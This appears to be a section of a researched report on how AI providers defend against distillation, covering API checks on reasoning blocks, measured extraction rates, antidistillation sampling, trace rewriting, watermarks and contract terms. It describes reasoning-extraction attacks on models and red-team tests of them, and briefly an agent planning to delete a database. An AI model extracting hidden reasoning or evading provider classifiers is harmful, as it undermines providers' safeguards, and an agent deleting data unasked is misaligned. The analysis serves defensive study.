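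OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its monitoring of network traffic and fixed the weakness. It said other companies' models had the same weakness, so it also shared what it had learned with the Frontier Model Forum. Outside researchers independently found a similar weakness and reported it to OpenAI in August. A provider that kept such a discovery to itself would gain an advantage over its competitors, but copiers would move on to the next company's API.

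### Tying reasoning to its conversation

Anthropic responded to this kind of extraction with a check described in *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers. The API now verifies that an encrypted block comes back with the same messages, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails with an error. Developers can instead have the API remove the affected blocks, in which case Claude answers without seeing its earlier reasoning.

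A second check prevents one account from using another account's reasoning. If an account sends a reasoning block from an account it isn't linked to, the API silently removes the block and continues. This protects private information that a leaked transcript might contain. It also hinders a copier who is banned and tries to continue from saved transcripts on a new account.

Anthropic introduced the checks in stages. In the table, new accounts are those created on or after 31 August 2026.

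| Models | Conversation check, new accounts | Conversation check, older accounts | Blocks work only for the account that created them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic first applied the conversation check to new accounts because distillation was most concentrated there. This spared established customers, but a copier with access to an older account can still avoid the check on Opus 5.5, a very strong model. This probably made older accounts more valuable to resellers. From Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 onwards, the check covers everyone, including customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

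OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models work similarly. 日本時事新聞 reports that if the customer's software edits an earlier part of the conversation, the API discards the reasoning that came after it.

### What the reported results measure

In October, Anthropic announced that its new defences had made the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The defences include the conversation check and a two-stage classifier. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and the range is wide. If distillers had been taking ten billion reasoning tokens, they would still get between 100 million and one billion. At 10,000 tokens per trace, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 traces, which is plenty to teach a good base model to reason about one subject.

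According to 日本時事新聞, the figure covers only Anthropic's own platform, so a copier that moved to a cloud company's version of Claude would count as a success. The figure also covers only reasoning. A copier that collects finished programs instead of reasoning traces may lose very little, because removing the explanations made no difference when Jiang trained a student model on programming answers.

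Anthropic can also only count the extraction that it detects. Let D be the detected amount and U the undetected amount, with 0 for before the change and 1 for after. The true reduction is

(D₀ + U₀) / (D₁ + U₁)

Suppose detected extraction falls from 100 units to 1. The table, again using invented numbers, shows how much the change in total extraction depends on the extraction that goes undetected.

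| Undetected extraction | Total before | Total after | True reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before or after | 100 | 1 | 100 times |
| Stays at 20 | 120 | 21 | 5.7 times |
| Rises from 20 to 50 | 120 | 51 | 2.4 times |

The last case is a real possibility, since a copier whose requests start to fail has good reason to look for a method that the provider doesn't recognise. Technical barriers offer some protection against this error. A check that rejects every altered conversation works whether or not Anthropic suspects the sender, so it should also reduce undetected extraction. Better classifiers don't offer the same assurance, because any extraction they miss is also left out of the count.

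Anthropic also says that it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. At 0.1%, a billion legitimate requests would lead to a million wrong blocks, as in the earlier example. The rate can also be much higher than this average for a few customers, such as tutoring companies. To calculate the rate, Anthropic has to decide which blocked requests were legitimate. If its reviewers, like the classifier, mistake a tutoring company's prompts for extraction, they will record the wrong blocks as correct.

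In OpenAI's tests, six attacking models tried to extract a target model's reasoning, adjusting their approach based on its responses. The attackers saw only what an outside customer would see.

| What the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

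An attacker can choose the easier target, which is now the current question, so the better comparison is between 54.0% and 0.9%, a 60-fold improvement. The headlines reported the larger fall, from 54.0% to 0.2%. To collect 1,000 traces, an attacker would have needed about 1,900 attempts on the old model and would need about 111,000 on the new one. The extra attempts cost money and give OpenAI many more chances to notice the campaign.

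Undetected extraction can't distort these tests, because they don't depend on catching real copiers. But they cover only the attacks that six models generated. OpenAI described the method behind the July campaign as novel, and someone who finds another new method could succeed far more often than 0.9% of the time and keep using it until OpenAI noticed. OpenAI advises other developers to record every successful attack and repeat them all whenever they change their defences. This stops old weaknesses from coming back but reveals little about new ones.

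OpenAI also says it takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, a number that rose sharply over the summer. This is the least informative of the published results, because the number would rise whether OpenAI got better at finding false accounts or copiers opened more of them. A reseller can also replace a banned account. In one or two busy weeks, OpenAI could act against as many accounts as the 15,000 suspicious users of July.

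### What the defences cost honest developers

Developers who build their own agents often have their software edit the conversation during a task. When the conversation exceeds the amount of text a model can handle, the software replaces the oldest messages with a summary. It may also shorten a long search result, insert a reminder or give the agent a new tool. Any of these edits can now cause an error with Claude or make GPT-6.2 lose part of its earlier reasoning.

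Developers can let the provider drop the reasoning, but the model then has to redo it. Anthropic warns that this can use many more output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap. If an edit makes Claude repeat 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the repetition costs $1 at Fable 5's launch price, so a service with 10,000 such edits a day would pay an extra $10,000 daily until it changed its software. The answers can also arrive later and be worse.

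Both companies offer replacements. Anthropic's API can now summarise old messages and lets developers add or remove tools without editing the earlier conversation. Developers who switch may save money, because the API can more often reuse work it has already done on an unchanged conversation. For many, switching will take a few days or weeks of programming. This defence against copying also gives Anthropic's product a small advantage, because companies that sell competing coding agents have to adapt their software, while people who use Claude Code don't have to change anything.

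Wrong blocks affect agents more than people who chat. Suppose an agent sends 200 requests during a task and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of them at random. The chance that at least one request fails is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

A well-designed agent can recover, but one that runs overnight without supervision might lose hours. The true rate should be lower, since 0.1% is the upper limit Anthropic gives. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic lists its charge for blocked requests and the changes to developers' software as disadvantages of its defences. OpenAI has not published a rate of wrong blocks, so its customers can't make this rough calculation.

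Hidden reasoning also makes an agent harder to audit. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them. He writes that the reasoning isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so seeing it can let someone stop the agent before it does damage. For example, an agent might write that it plans to delete an old database to free up space, several steps before it deletes it.

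OpenAI had hidden its models' full reasoning traces since its first reasoning model, so the defences O'Shei criticises took little away from customers who followed the rules. His objection is to hiding the traces at all, and it is a good one. Customers can still read a summary, log every command and require approval for dangerous ones. But a summary may omit the one sentence that would worry a reader, and approving every command defeats much of the purpose of an agent. A hospital or bank that needs a complete record of why an agent acted therefore has a reason to choose an open-weight model, whose full reasoning it can store and inspect.

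## Changing or marking a model's output to deter copying

OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' reasoning, but copiers can still train on the answers, programs and summaries that customers receive. Researchers have proposed two defences. A provider could alter this text so that a model trained on it learns little, or put a hidden statistical mark in it and later look for traces of the mark in a rival's model.

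### Choosing words that teach badly

When a language model writes, it usually has several acceptable next tokens to choose from. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that makes the model favour tokens that would harm a student model trained on them.

The provider can't know which model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in student:

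1. The provider calculates which small change to the stand-in's weights would increase its errors fastest on a set of problems, such as school mathematics.
2. It makes a second copy of the stand-in with that change. This copy is slightly worse at the problems.
3. Before the teacher picks a token, both copies compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
4. The provider raises the teacher's chance of picking tokens that are more probable in the worse copy than in the original, and lowers its chance of picking the others.

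Training on a token changes a student's weights so that the token becomes more probable. If the token is more probable in the worse copy, this change tends to move the student in the same harmful direction. The score for each possible token x is

d(x) = [log p_worse(x) − log p_original(x)] / ε

where ε is the size of the change to the weights. The teacher then picks x with a probability proportional to

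exp(log p_teacher(x) / T + λ · d(x))

T is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defence. When λ is 0, the teacher's output is unchanged. Suppose T is 1 and the teacher gives the correct number a 98% probability and a stray word 2%. If λ · d(x) is 0 for the number and 3 for the stray word, the stray word's probability rises to 29%. Halving λ reduces that to 8%.

Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher, a Qwen model as the stand-in and a Llama model as the student. Although the stand-in and the student came from different families, the defence made the student worse than it had been before any distillation, while the teacher still solved 70% of the problems. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's choices more random, can also spoil the training data, but doing the same damage this way reduced the teacher's accuracy to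 20%.

The defence makes the teacher much less accurate. In *Answer-then-Edit*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that the same teacher scored 90.7% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, without the defence and 71.7% with it, which means it gave about three times as many wrong answers.

The text also becomes strange. In one example from Savani and colleagues, the teacher model had to work out a painter's monthly sales, with the method set to a strength that left the model's accuracy at 70.8%. It wrote "fiber" several times, said it could not help with painting charges, and then solved the problem correctly. A test that checks only the final answer counts this as a success, so *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should also measure whether the reasoning is fluent and usable.

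### Rewriting the reasoning afterwards

A provider can avoid garbled text by letting the teacher answer normally and rewriting its reasoning afterwards. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) used a second model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, to do the rewriting. They had a model propose rewriting instructions, trained small student models on the rewritten reasoning, and used the results to propose more damaging instructions.

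With the best instructions, student models with 1 to 3 billion parameters scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. The rewriting cut student accuracy by up to 61.3% compared with training on the original traces. More capable students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they were better at learning the bad reasoning.

The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. This gain depended on the rewriting model being much larger than the teacher, with about 120 billion parameters compared to 7 billion. A frontier provider has no stronger model to correct its best one.

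Li and colleagues use a more elaborate procedure. A small model reduces the teacher's reasoning to an outline, and a program merges some of the steps. The teacher then writes the outline up in dense, formal prose that leaves out the intermediate working. The final answer stays the same, so the teacher's accuracy can't fall. They compared their method with antidistillation sampling and with DOGe, which retrains the last layer of the teacher. These are the GSM8K scores:

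| Defence | Teacher | Llama student (3 billion parameters) | Qwen student (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 66.3% | 74.2% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 71.7% | 28.4% | 38.9% |
| DOGe | 91.8% | 61.9% | 72.8% |
| Answer-then-Edit | 90.7% | 19.0% | 11.2% |

Answer-then-Edit also did best on MATH and on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. It about doubled the time needed to process a request. A provider could accept this delay for a few suspicious accounts but would hardly want it on every request.

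An AI judge rated the edited reasoning at most 6.2% less natural than the original, compared with 27.2% to 46.8% less natural for antidistillation sampling. But prose can read smoothly and still be hard to learn from. Li and colleagues applied cognitive load theory in reverse; educational researchers use it to design lessons that are easy to follow. Text that hides the steps from a student model probably hides them from a human student too. This doesn't affect customers who only need the answer, but those who want to check the reasoning lose most of what they paid for.

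### Why the tests disagree

Jiang reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *DistillGuard*, after testing nine versions of the simpler defences. These defences included paraphrasing the teacher's answers, replacing some with wrong ones, cutting long answers short, and removing the reasoning. Each student was tested in mathematics, programming and conversation. In 26 of the 27 results, the student kept at least 93% of the score it reached without any defence. The only large effect was in mathematics, from removing the reasoning.

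Some defences hurt customers more than copiers. When Jiang replaced 30% of the teacher model's answers with plausible wrong ones, the student model's mathematics score fell only from 67.8% to 66.6%, while the teacher's own score fell by almost a quarter. Paraphrasing damaged the programs the teacher wrote and gave no real protection against copying.

Jiang also reports that removing the reasoning cut the teacher's mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%, and concludes that this defence makes the model much less useful to honest users. The 12.6% figure is suspicious, because deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't make the answer wrong. The procedure may also have lost or damaged many answers. If so, bad answers in the training data would partly explain the student's poor score, and hiding reasoning would harm honest users less, and protect less against copying, than the experiment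 suggests.

The positive and negative results are compatible because the methods changed different things. Jiang's paraphrases kept all the steps of an argument, while Li and colleagues deliberately removed or obscured them. When Li and colleagues stopped after making the outline, the Llama student's score had already fallen from 66.3% to 44.3%, almost half of the total drop. In these experiments, hiding the reasoning therefore hurt the student model's performance, while rewording it had little effect.

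The student models also differed. Jiang's was larger and had already been post-trained, so it could solve many of the problems before it saw the teacher's answers. Most of the students in the rewriting experiments were small base models that depended much more on the traces. Companies that copy frontier models usually start with models far stronger than any of these.

The largest disagreement is about the copier. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, point out that researchers had mostly tested these defences against someone who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. They propose that every claim about a defence should state three assumptions:

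- how many requests the copier can afford
- how many different prompts it has
- which features of the API it can use, and what it gets back

They repeated the antidistillation sampling experiment with the same models but changed these assumptions, using defence settings that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. Under the original assumptions, the defence cut student accuracy by about 40% while reducing teacher accuracy by 20%. Basic processing of the collected text, which needs no extra requests, recovered much of the accuracy the student had lost. At the three weakest settings, a copier that could make twice as many requests as it had prompts recovered almost all of it. Adding one API feature that some providers offer nearly cancelled the defence at every setting they tested.

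If a defence makes answers worse, honest customers who get a bad answer will ask again, so the provider has to allow for the extra requests. A copier can then make just as many requests without standing out. The more the defence damages the answers, the more extra requests the provider has to allow.

Ma and colleagues tested two ways a copier might adapt to their rewriting, and both made the student perform even worse. But they chose the attacks on their own defence, and nobody has shown that it would survive a well-funded attempt to defeat it. Libon and colleagues studied only antidistillation sampling, so nobody has shown that rewriting fails in the same way either. All these experiments stopped after fine-tuning, and Javaheri and colleagues' results on reinforcement learning suggest that a copier with enough chips can make up for poor traces.

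Even a perfect defence of this kind would probably not ruin a rival's model. If a student gets worse after training on a provider's answers, its developer will throw the answers away. Effects as large as those in the table would probably show up in the small trial models that developers train first. The defence would still be useful, because it would make the answers worthless as training data.

### A watermark made of word choices

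Marking the output still lets a copier learn from the text, but may leave evidence that they did. The best-known method comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before the model picks a token, a program combines a secret key with the preceding token or tokens and uses the result to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list". The program then slightly raises the score of every green token. The list changes with the preceding text, so no word is green everywhere, and a reader sees nothing unusual.

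The bonus mainly matters where the model has several good options. After "The answer is therefore", many continuations would work, so the bonus can lead the model to pick a green one. In the middle of a calculation, only one digit may be right, and a small bonus won't change which digit the model outputs. This makes mathematics and code harder to mark than essays.

Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If each list contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary, then unmarked text of N tokens should contain about γN green ones. The test measures how far the actual number, G, is from that:

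z = (G − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance difference. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and a suspect model writes 10,000 tokens. Chance alone would make about 2,500 of them green, with a standard deviation of 43.3. If the provider finds 2,650, then

z = 150 / 43.3 ≈ 3.5

A result at least this high occurs by chance about once in 3,800 tests. That is strong evidence if the provider tested one model, but weaker evidence if it tested many. A provider that tried 1,000 keys on a model that was not trained on its output would have about a 23% chance of at least one such result. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a stricter threshold of z > 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000.

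The share of green tokens in this example is only 26.5%, compared with the expected 25%. A small excess like this becomes clear if the provider collects enough text:

| Tokens | Green tokens expected | Green tokens found | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 265 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,650 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 26,500 | 11.0 |

The calculation treats each token as independent evidence, so if the model repeats a phrase a hundred times, the tokens in that phrase should count only once.

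### How the mark survives in a student

A student model learns the word patterns that the key produced without ever seeing the key. If the teacher used "therefore" unusually often after a certain pair of words because "therefore" was green there, the student learns to do the same. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect radioactivity, because the marked text contaminates the model that trains on it.

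The trace is faint, and it appears only after word sequences that the student saw in marked training text, because the green list for any other sequence is unrelated to what the student learned. Sander and colleagues therefore test a suspect model on text like the teacher's and score up to millions of tokens. They also ignore sequences that already appear in the prompt, since a model that merely repeats marked text from its prompt would otherwise be mistaken for one trained on marked text.

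In their main experiment, the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, and trained other Llama models on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. When 5% of the training text was marked, the test could detect the marked text with a p-value below 10⁻⁵, meaning a model trained on no marked text would give such a strong result less than once in 100,000 tests.

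That result required access to the student's weights so that the testers could read its probabilities directly. A provider can also test a model available only through an API. The evidence is then much weaker, but it gets stronger if the provider has saved the answers it sent to a suspected copier. When 10% of the saved answers had gone into the student's training data, the p-value fell below 10⁻³⁰.

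*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) confirms that a student model can learn its teacher's watermark. But the student may lose the watermark if it later trains on unwatermarked text, as any real developer's model will. Watermarks that distort the teacher's word choices less also take far more examples to learn, so a provider that wants to leave its customers' text almost untouched gets weaker evidence against copiers.

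Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, tried to improve this trade. They combine the green list with the stand-in student from antidistillation sampling, but use it to make the mark easier to learn instead of making the student worse. Each token gets a bonus of

bonus(x) = q(x) × (g(x) − L)

Here q(x) is the stand-in's probability for the token, g(x) is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and L is the total probability of the green tokens. Suppose the stand-in gives 50% to one green token, 10% to another and 40% to a red one. Then L is 0.6, and the bonuses are +0.20, +0.04 and −0.24. An ordinary green-list watermark would give both green tokens the same bonus. The new method gives a larger bonus to the likelier one, which a student would more easily learn to prefer.

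On GSM8K, this method lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy. It also worked better than the ordinary watermark for conversation and code. But a p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence for accusing a company, because one in 100 models that hadn't copied the teacher could produce it. In a test with a much stronger mark, the teacher solved only 52% of the problems.

Part of the gap between these results and those of Sander and colleagues comes from the statistics. Xu and colleagues use a more cautious formula with fewer assumptions, p = exp(−2N(G/N − γ)²). For 2,650 green tokens out of 10,000, it gives a p-value of about 0.011, some 40 times larger than the z-test gives. School mathematics also allows little variation in the teacher model's wording.

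Ma and colleagues had a rewriting model insert a secret association, in the form "trigger = target", into 10% of the teacher's reasoning traces. To test a suspect model, they gave it the trigger and checked whether it produced the target. With 20 questions, they detected the mark in 99% to 100% of trials for all three student models, and the rewriting slightly raised the teacher's accuracy. In the same experiment, a green-list watermark reduced the teacher's accuracy from 88.8% to 71.2% and went undetected in two of the three students.

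The comparison favours the trigger, because 20 questions are too few for a method that relies on counting thousands of tokens. The evidence for "essentially no false alarms" is also limited. Each result came from 100 trials that repeated the test on the same few models, and the false alarm rate reached 2% in one case. These trials can't establish how often a provider would wrongly accuse one of the world's many innocent models.

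### What a positive test proves

A high z means that the model probably trained on text carrying the provider's mark, but the provider can't tell from z how the developer got the text. People post chatbot answers on forums, publish articles written with Claude, and commit code it wrote to public repositories. A developer that collects web pages for pretraining will pick up such text without opening an account with the provider. Workers paid to write training examples may also use a chatbot without telling their employer.

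A more sensitive test makes this problem worse, because z measures how certain the detection is, not how much was copied. If 25.15% of a model's tokens were green instead of 25%, a test of 10 million tokens would still give a z of about 11. An excess that small could easily come from text on the open web.

A provider could strengthen its case by running the same test on other recent models trained on web text. If they show a small excess and the suspect shows a large one, ordinary web text is a less likely explanation. The provider could also look at material that people rarely publish, such as long records of an agent at work.

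A provider would get the most specific evidence by giving a suspected group of accounts its own key or trigger. If a rival's model later showed that mark, its training data must have included answers sent to that group, or text derived from them, unless someone had imitated the mark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* describes how an attacker can train a model to write with another provider's watermark to damage that provider's reputation. Text from such a model could contaminate other developers' data. Even a genuine mark might not identify who ran the accounts, because a reseller could have sold the same answers to several companies.

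Even so, a watermark test would be better evidence than most of what providers have published about the extraction campaigns. A provider could give its watermark key to an independent expert, who could repeat the test. Moonshot and several of the other accused companies publish their models' weights, so the expert could run the most sensitive version of the test on those models. Together with account records, a positive result could connect the fraud to a finished model, though it would not prove fraud by itself.

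### Worse answers for suspected customers

Marking text can be nearly harmless to honest customers, but altering it to make it worse for training also makes it worse for them. The American agencies recommend giving altered answers only to suspected distillers, but suspicion is often wrong. In the earlier hypothetical example, the classifier wrongly flagged a million requests. If the provider used antidistillation sampling on every flagged request, and accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.7%, honest customers would get about 190,000 more wrong answers.

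Judging whole accounts would avoid most of this harm, but the remaining mistakes would affect customers whose work looks like extraction, such as a tutoring company. Its pupils would get explanations that the provider had deliberately made hard to learn from.

The best argument for secretly giving copiers worse answers is that a refusal prompts them to move to new accounts. If they don't notice the change, they may spend weeks collecting useless data. People who open accounts under false names also have little right to complain about the quality of the service.

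But honest customers can't report a mistake they can't see, which was also an objection to the hidden limits in Fable 5. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) goes further and designs its changes to be hard to detect. Its method alters only a few influential parts of the reasoning so that the rest stays coherent, which, if it works, also makes a wrongly suspected customer less likely to find out.

A provider that is sure enough of its evidence to sabotage an account's answers could close the account instead. If it is less sure, it can ask for proof of identity, return shorter summaries, or mark the answers and wait. These measures slow a copier less than perfect sabotage would, but perfect sabotage doesn't exist, and an honest customer subjected to these measures by mistake can recover.

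### What providers are known to do

No provider has announced using antidistillation sampling or Ma and Li's rewriting methods. Libon and colleagues say that providers already alter output in simpler ways, including by summarizing reasoning. They also cite an analysis of leaked source code for Claude Code, according to which Anthropic's API secretly added descriptions of fake tools to the instructions in some sessions. These would presumably make a recorded session less useful for training an agent. The code leaked in March 2026, and Anthropic may have changed the system since.

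Watermarks are widely used, but to identify AI-generated text rather than to deter copying. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026 mark all the text they generate, including text that customers receive through the API, Claude Code and other companies' cloud platforms. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with European transparency rules but applies it worldwide. Google has used a similar watermark for Gemini for two years, according to *Google Is Not Going to Stop Ranking Your Claude-Assisted Content*, a blog post by the marketing agency Seer Interactive.

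Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that uses a secret key to run a kind of tournament between possible tokens. iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026) reports that the mark has no practical effect on quality and contains nothing that could identify a user, organisation or chat. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means that finding the mark in a rival's model would show that the model had trained on Claude's text, not whose account the text came from. The mark may also be hard to find, since a watermark that barely affects the text is harder for a model trained on that text to learn.

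Outsiders can't easily check how the mark works. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried to detect it in Claude Fable 5.1 without the key. The first ten versions of the test found nothing. A redesigned version found a clear pattern that was missing from two Claude models that were then unmarked. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly enough to break the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, and an unmarked Qwen model could also produce a pattern of similar size. By November, Anthropic listed the two comparison models as marked, and one of them had developed the same kind of pattern with no refusals. This makes a real watermark the most likely explanation, but the audit's official result was inconclusive.

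Anthropic plans to let others check text for the mark through an API, but it has not published a test of a competitor's model for it. The watermark cannot settle the most prominent accusation, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Fable 5, because Moonshot released K3 in July, before Anthropic launched its first marked models.

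## Contract terms that forbid building competing models

Evidence that a rival trained a model on a provider's answers is useful in court only if the training broke a contract or a law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all restrict such training in their terms for business customers. The terms differ in which projects they allow, and providers have mostly enforced them by closing accounts rather than suing.

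### What the four providers forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service", and give training competing AI models as an example. This covers having Claude write the training code for a rival model as well as training the model on Claude's text, since both use the service to build a competing product. Customers may not help anyone else do it either, though Anthropic can approve exceptions.

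Anthropic's terms don't define "competing". Read literally, the ban covers Cursor's code editor, which competes with Claude Code and runs partly on Claude. But another clause lets customers use Claude to power their own products, so either Anthropic means something narrower or it has approved products like Cursor's one by one. Courts often read an unclear clause against the party that wrote it. Anthropic tries to prevent this by stating in its terms that neither side counts as the drafter.

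OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, which a newer version replaced in January 2026, forbids customers to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its products and services. The clause applies only to models, so it allows competing apps. It probably covers engineering help as well as training data, because a training script written by Codex is also output, and a company that runs the script is using it to develop a model.

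OpenAI makes two exceptions. Customers can fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service, and they can train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute or sell those models. The second exception would cover the insurer in the first section, which trained a small model to sort its emails.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) forbid customers to "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services", which also covers engineering help. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, lists a ban on developing competing models in the version dated March 2026. Google Cloud, which sells to larger businesses, has had separate terms. According to a 2024 copy in *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, customers could not use a service to develop models that compete with that specific service, or use generated output to develop models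 that compete with any Google service or software.

xAI's business terms now come from SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers to "use any Output to train" any AI system unless their order form allows it. The new model doesn't have to compete with Grok, so the insurer's email classifier would break this contract. On the other hand, the clause seems to be about training data. A customer could probably have Grok write a training pipeline, although a lawyer might argue that running Grok's script is also using output to train a model. SpaceXSI's separate acceptable use policy applies too.

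| Provider | Must the new model compete? | Training on answers | Having the model write training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| OpenAI | Yes | Forbidden, except for private classifiers | Probably forbidden |
| Google (Gemini API) | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| SpaceXSI | No | Forbidden | Probably allowed |

The customer owns the output under the Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI terms, and Google promises not to claim ownership of it. A customer can therefore own a text and still break the contract by training a model on it.

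Buying through another company rarely avoids the ban. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* repeats Anthropic's clause, and so do the Anthropic terms offered by Carahsoft, which sells software to American government agencies. Under Google Cloud's 2024 terms, models from other companies were subject to their developers' conditions. A customer may also face a second ban from the maker of the product it uses. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service*, which cover a coding agent, forbid customers to use the agent to build competing products or to train AI models on its output unless Cognition agrees in writing.

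A negotiated contract can allow more than the standard terms do. In OpenAI's agreement, the order form overrides the standard terms wherever they conflict, and SpaceXSI's order form can permit training. Outsiders usually can't see these documents, and a large company that trains on GPT's answers may have paid for the right to do so.

### Licences that allow distillation

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it, and stated that developers may distil it to train other language models. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a similarly permissive licence. The US agencies list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, but that model's licence does not forbid using its output to train a competing model.

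Some open-weight licences forbid building competing models. xAI's licence for Grok 2 forbids using the model or its outputs to train other general-purpose models. Meta's early Llama licences forbade using Llama's output to improve other language models. From Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, Meta allowed this, provided the new model's name begins with "Llama".

Releasing a distilled model under a permissive licence also weakens the original provider's control over models derived from it. Suppose OpenAI is right that DeepSeek trained R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models. A developer who then distils R1 has DeepSeek's permission and no contract with OpenAI. OpenAI could still object to what DeepSeek did, but it would have little control over the thousands of people who downloaded R1.

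### Three projects under the terms

Suppose a law firm saves 50,000 answers about contracts and trains a model that only its own lawyers use. This breaks SpaceXSI's terms. OpenAI's exception for classifiers doesn't cover the model, because it writes text, so whether OpenAI's terms allow it depends on whether it competes with OpenAI. The firm doesn't sell the model, but it will buy less from OpenAI. The exception suggests that OpenAI reads "compete" broadly, since otherwise a classifier used only inside a company would hardly need one. Anthropic's and Google's wording doesn't make clear whether the model is allowed, so a careful firm would ask for permission.

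A company that sells a coding product and has a provider's agent write the training code for its own model breaks Anthropic's and Google's terms, and probably OpenAI's, even if it never trains the model on the agent's output. Read literally, Anthropic's clause also forbids the company's engineers from using Claude to fix its billing page, because that counts as building a competing product. OpenAI's clause doesn't cover the billing page because no model is being built.

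In the third project, a laboratory buys conversations from someone who accepted the provider's terms. The seller breaks Anthropic's contract if the sale supports the laboratory's attempt to build a competing model. The seller breaks SpaceXSI's contract by permitting someone else to train on the output. OpenAI's clause is less clear about whether it covers a seller who doesn't train a model, though it also forbids extracting data in ways the service doesn't permit.

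The laboratory has not agreed to the provider's terms. A provider could sue it for inducing the seller to break the contract, but would generally have to prove that the laboratory knew about the contract and either intended the seller to break it or knew the seller would. Proving this may be easy if the laboratory ordered the data collection but hard if it bought a finished dataset. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues got much of their data without a seller, from conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online.

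### Suing for breach of contract

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that these terms are much weaker than they look. People broke them constantly, but no developer had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek money or a court order. Henderson and Lemley thought developers had good reason to hold back, because they might lose.

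To enforce the terms, a provider would have to identify someone who accepted them. This is easy when the customer is a known company with a signed order form. In the extraction campaigns, the person who clicked "agree" was often a reseller using a false name, and the company that trained the model could say it had never had a contract. The provider would then have to prove that the reseller acted for that company and that the company trained its model on the answers the reseller collected. Account records help prove the link to the company, and a watermark in the answers may help prove they were used in training.

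The provider also has to put a dollar figure on the harm, and Anthropic's own terms limit what it can recover. They exclude lost profits from each side's liability and cap the total at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have cost about $190,000 at Fable 5's price, according to the estimate in the section on the campaigns. If those terms applied and the estimate were right, Anthropic could recover at most that much for the breach, even if the answers were worth far more to DeepSeek.

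Anthropic might get around the limit on damages by proving fraud. California law governs its contracts with most customers outside Europe, and the state's supreme court ruled in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract can't cap damages for wilful injury. The ruling does allow caps on damages for a pure breach of contract, so Anthropic would want to show that the customer had also committed a separate wrong, such as lying to open the account.

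OpenAI's 2025 agreement protects it better, because it lets OpenAI claim lost profits when a customer breaks the usage restrictions, and the 12-month cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct. OpenAI would still have to show which sales it lost to the student model and how much of that model's success came from OpenAI's answers. Nobody outside the accused companies has been able to measure that contribution.

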